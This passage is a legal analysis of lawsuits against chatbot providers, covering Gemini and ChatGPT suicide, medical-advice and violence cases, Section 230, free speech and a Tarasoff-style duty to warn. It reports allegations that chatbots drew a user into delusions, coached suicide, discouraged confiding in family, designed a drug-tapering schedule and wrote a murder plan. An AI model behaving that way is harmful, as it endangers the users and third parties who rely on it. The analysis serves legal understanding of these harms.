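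Google faces a suit over its own chatbot, Gemini. Joel Gavalas alleges that over two months of conversations Gemini drew his son Jonathan into a delusional "war" and then coached him to suicide. Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. If Google is right, the case will test whether a notice and a hotline number are enough to avoid liability when the rest of the conversation contradicts them.

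Other plaintiffs are suing over medical advice. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT mixed inaccurate medical advice with spiritual guidance, leading him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that kept her alive, which they call practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A third plaintiff makes a similar claim about advice on mental health treatment, which he says led to a crisis (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* (2026)).

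Causation may be easier to prove in these cases than in a suicide, because the patient followed the advice and wanted to get well. Whether it was reasonable to rely on a general assistant is harder to settle. OpenAI's terms tell users not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. Yet in January 2026 the company introduced ChatGPT Health, a section for medical questions, which it described as supporting care rather than replacing it. That launch makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not foresee users asking such questions.

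### Terms of service and misuse

A provider usually cites its terms of service first, which may cap damages, disclaim advice or forbid certain uses. These terms can matter in a subscription dispute but offer much less protection against claims for death or injury. A seller generally cannot use a contract to escape liability for physical harm from a defective product, and minors can usually cancel their contracts. The terms also do not bind a stranger whom a user attacks.

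Misuse is a better defence, but only if the seller could not reasonably have foreseen it. A provider that forbids talk of self-harm evidently expects some users to bring it up, and OpenAI has published estimates of how many do. But if a user deliberately defeats a safeguard, a jury might put part of the blame on the user and reduce the damages. This seems fair for an adult who spends hours looking for a way round a refusal, but much less fair for a child who only claims to be writing a story.

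Since January 2026, California law has also barred companies that develop or use AI, including chatbot providers, from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### Suicide and causation

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation. Exceptions include cases where the defendant caused the mental state that left the victim unable to resist the impulse, or had a duty to prevent the suicide. It would be strange for a provider to run a crisis protocol because its users may be suicidal and then argue that a suicide was too remote to consider.

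The family still has to show that the chatbot made a real difference. In California, it must have been a *substantial factor* in the harm, but not necessarily the only cause. Chat logs give unusually detailed evidence of what the chatbot wrote and how the person responded, but they cannot show what the person would have done without it, especially if the illness began years earlier. The studies of loneliness and dependence do not settle this either, because they measure small average effects in groups. In some cases, the most convincing evidence may be a specific exchange, such as one in which the user wanted to confide in his mother and the chatbot talked him out of it.

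### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, a person defamed in a forum post usually has to sue the author, not the forum. Section 230 does not cover information that the service helped to create, even in part. A chatbot's replies are new text from the provider's own system, so this defence looks weak for chatbot providers. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube, though the Court did not decide the point.

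OpenAI has nevertheless raised Section 230 as a defense in *Raine*. That defense is stronger when a user wrote a character's description and the chatbot merely displayed it. But the complaint in *Garcia* alleged that even characters written by users relied mainly on the company's programming and training data. The *Garcia* rulings on product status and duty did not rest on Section 230, and no court appears to have decided how it applies to a chatbot's own words.

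The First Amendment is the more serious defence. Courts have rejected claims that films, video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* caused deaths, partly because they did not regard ideas as products. Character Technologies argued that its chatbots deserved the same protection and that users had a right to receive the chatbots' output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything.

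*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls this analysis cursory. The criticism has some force, since people read a chatbot's replies for their meaning, and that meaning allegedly did the harm. The case settled before an appeals court could examine the question. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope.

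Treating a chatbot's output as speech would not protect every reply. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a nurse had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging suicide but upheld its ban on assisting it, which covers giving instructions. Applied to a chatbot, this would leave a provider more exposed for explaining a suicide method than for a romantic message such as "come home". Claims about age checks, alerts or a missing crisis protocol are even less vulnerable to a free-speech defence, because a court can decide them without judging any idea. A court could not do this for a claim that the chatbot was too affectionate, because its affection consists of words.

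### A duty to warn other people

People injured by ChatGPT users, and the families of those killed, now want courts to hold OpenAI to something like the *Tarasoff* duty, which requires therapists to protect people their patients threaten.

When OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account over scenarios of gun violence, its staff debated telling the police but decided against it. Victims and their families accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. OpenAI filed a motion to dismiss, which became public in largely unredacted form several weeks later, on 7 December 2026, according to 凤凰网. In the motion, OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company also says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional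 help more than 500 times. The court has not yet ruled on the motion.

In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI similarly argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The duty in *Tarasoff* grew out of a relationship in which a trained person assesses a patient, and it usually requires an identifiable victim. ChatGPT, by contrast, is a general assistant, and a description of gun violence may not name anyone. The earlier figures for false alerts suggest that if courts required a warning for every alert, providers would report thousands of harmless people.

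But *Tarasoff* also depended on what the therapist knew. He had concluded that his patient was dangerous and had told the campus police, who let the man go. Nobody warned the wohe went on to kill. A provider whose staff have read the conversations and banned the user knows much more than one whose software has only flagged a phrase. A narrow duty could begin once trained reviewers find a credible threat to an identifiable person. That duty would be easier to justify for a chatbot described as a therapist, but a court would still have to extend it, because most states' statutes on the duty apply only to licensed professionals.

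A suit by a woman who fears her former boyfriend comes closer to meeting these conditions. OpenAI says it suspended his account when it was first informed of the situation, but her lawyer accuses it of refusing to act for months. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that the account stay blocked and that the woman's lawyers receive his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order protects her for now but does not decide whether OpenAI owed her a duty.

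Claims that a chatbot actively helped an attacker do not depend on the duty to warn in *Tarasoff*. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced a woman's delusions about her husband and wrote a plan for killing him. A court could find that the provider had a duty not to supply such a plan, even if it had no duty to warn anyone.

### One injury under four descriptions

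The user in the earlier crisis example hinted at suicide on Monday and asked about a safe dose of her sleeping pills on Thursday. Suppose the chatbot replies only with a dose. She takes far more than that, survives with permanent injuries, and sues in California.

| Version | How the description helps her | The provider's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Hardly at all, though it promises "answers to any question" | The question looked like an ordinary one about medicine |
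| Companion | It invites her to share secrets and feel less alone | A friend is not a clinician |
| Stress coach | It promises better sleep, which makes a question about sleeping pills foreseeable | The app is for everyday stress, not suicidal thoughts |
| Therapist | It offers proven treatment for depression, an illness that raises the risk of suicide | She exceeded the dose that the chatbot gave |

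Her strongest argument against all four is that the chatbot keeps a memory, but its provider did not design it to connect Monday's message with Thursday's question. On Conway's reasoning, that is a defect in the app, not an idea it expressed. The provider would answer that the number was correct and that she ignored it. She would so have to persuade a jury that asking about her safety or referring her to a hotline would probably have stopped her.

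The description strengthens her claim most against the therapist version. She could argue that its provider should have met the standard expected of a therapist, that the claim "proven" was false, and that she stopped looking for other treatment because of it. She could also cite its sale without FDA authorisation as evidence of carelessness, though courts differ on whether breaking the law that requires authorisation proves negligence. The entertainment notice would not help the provider much.

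A chatbot's description could also change how a jury divides the blame. Suppose a user's losses come to $3 million. Under California's rules, she would receive $1.2 million if the jury held her 60% responsible for her losses because she relied on a chatbot described as a general assistant, and $2.4 million if it held her only 20% responsible because the chatbot was described as a therapist. In Florida, someone who is more than half to blame usually recovers nothing, so she would receive nothing in the first case and $2.4 million in the second.
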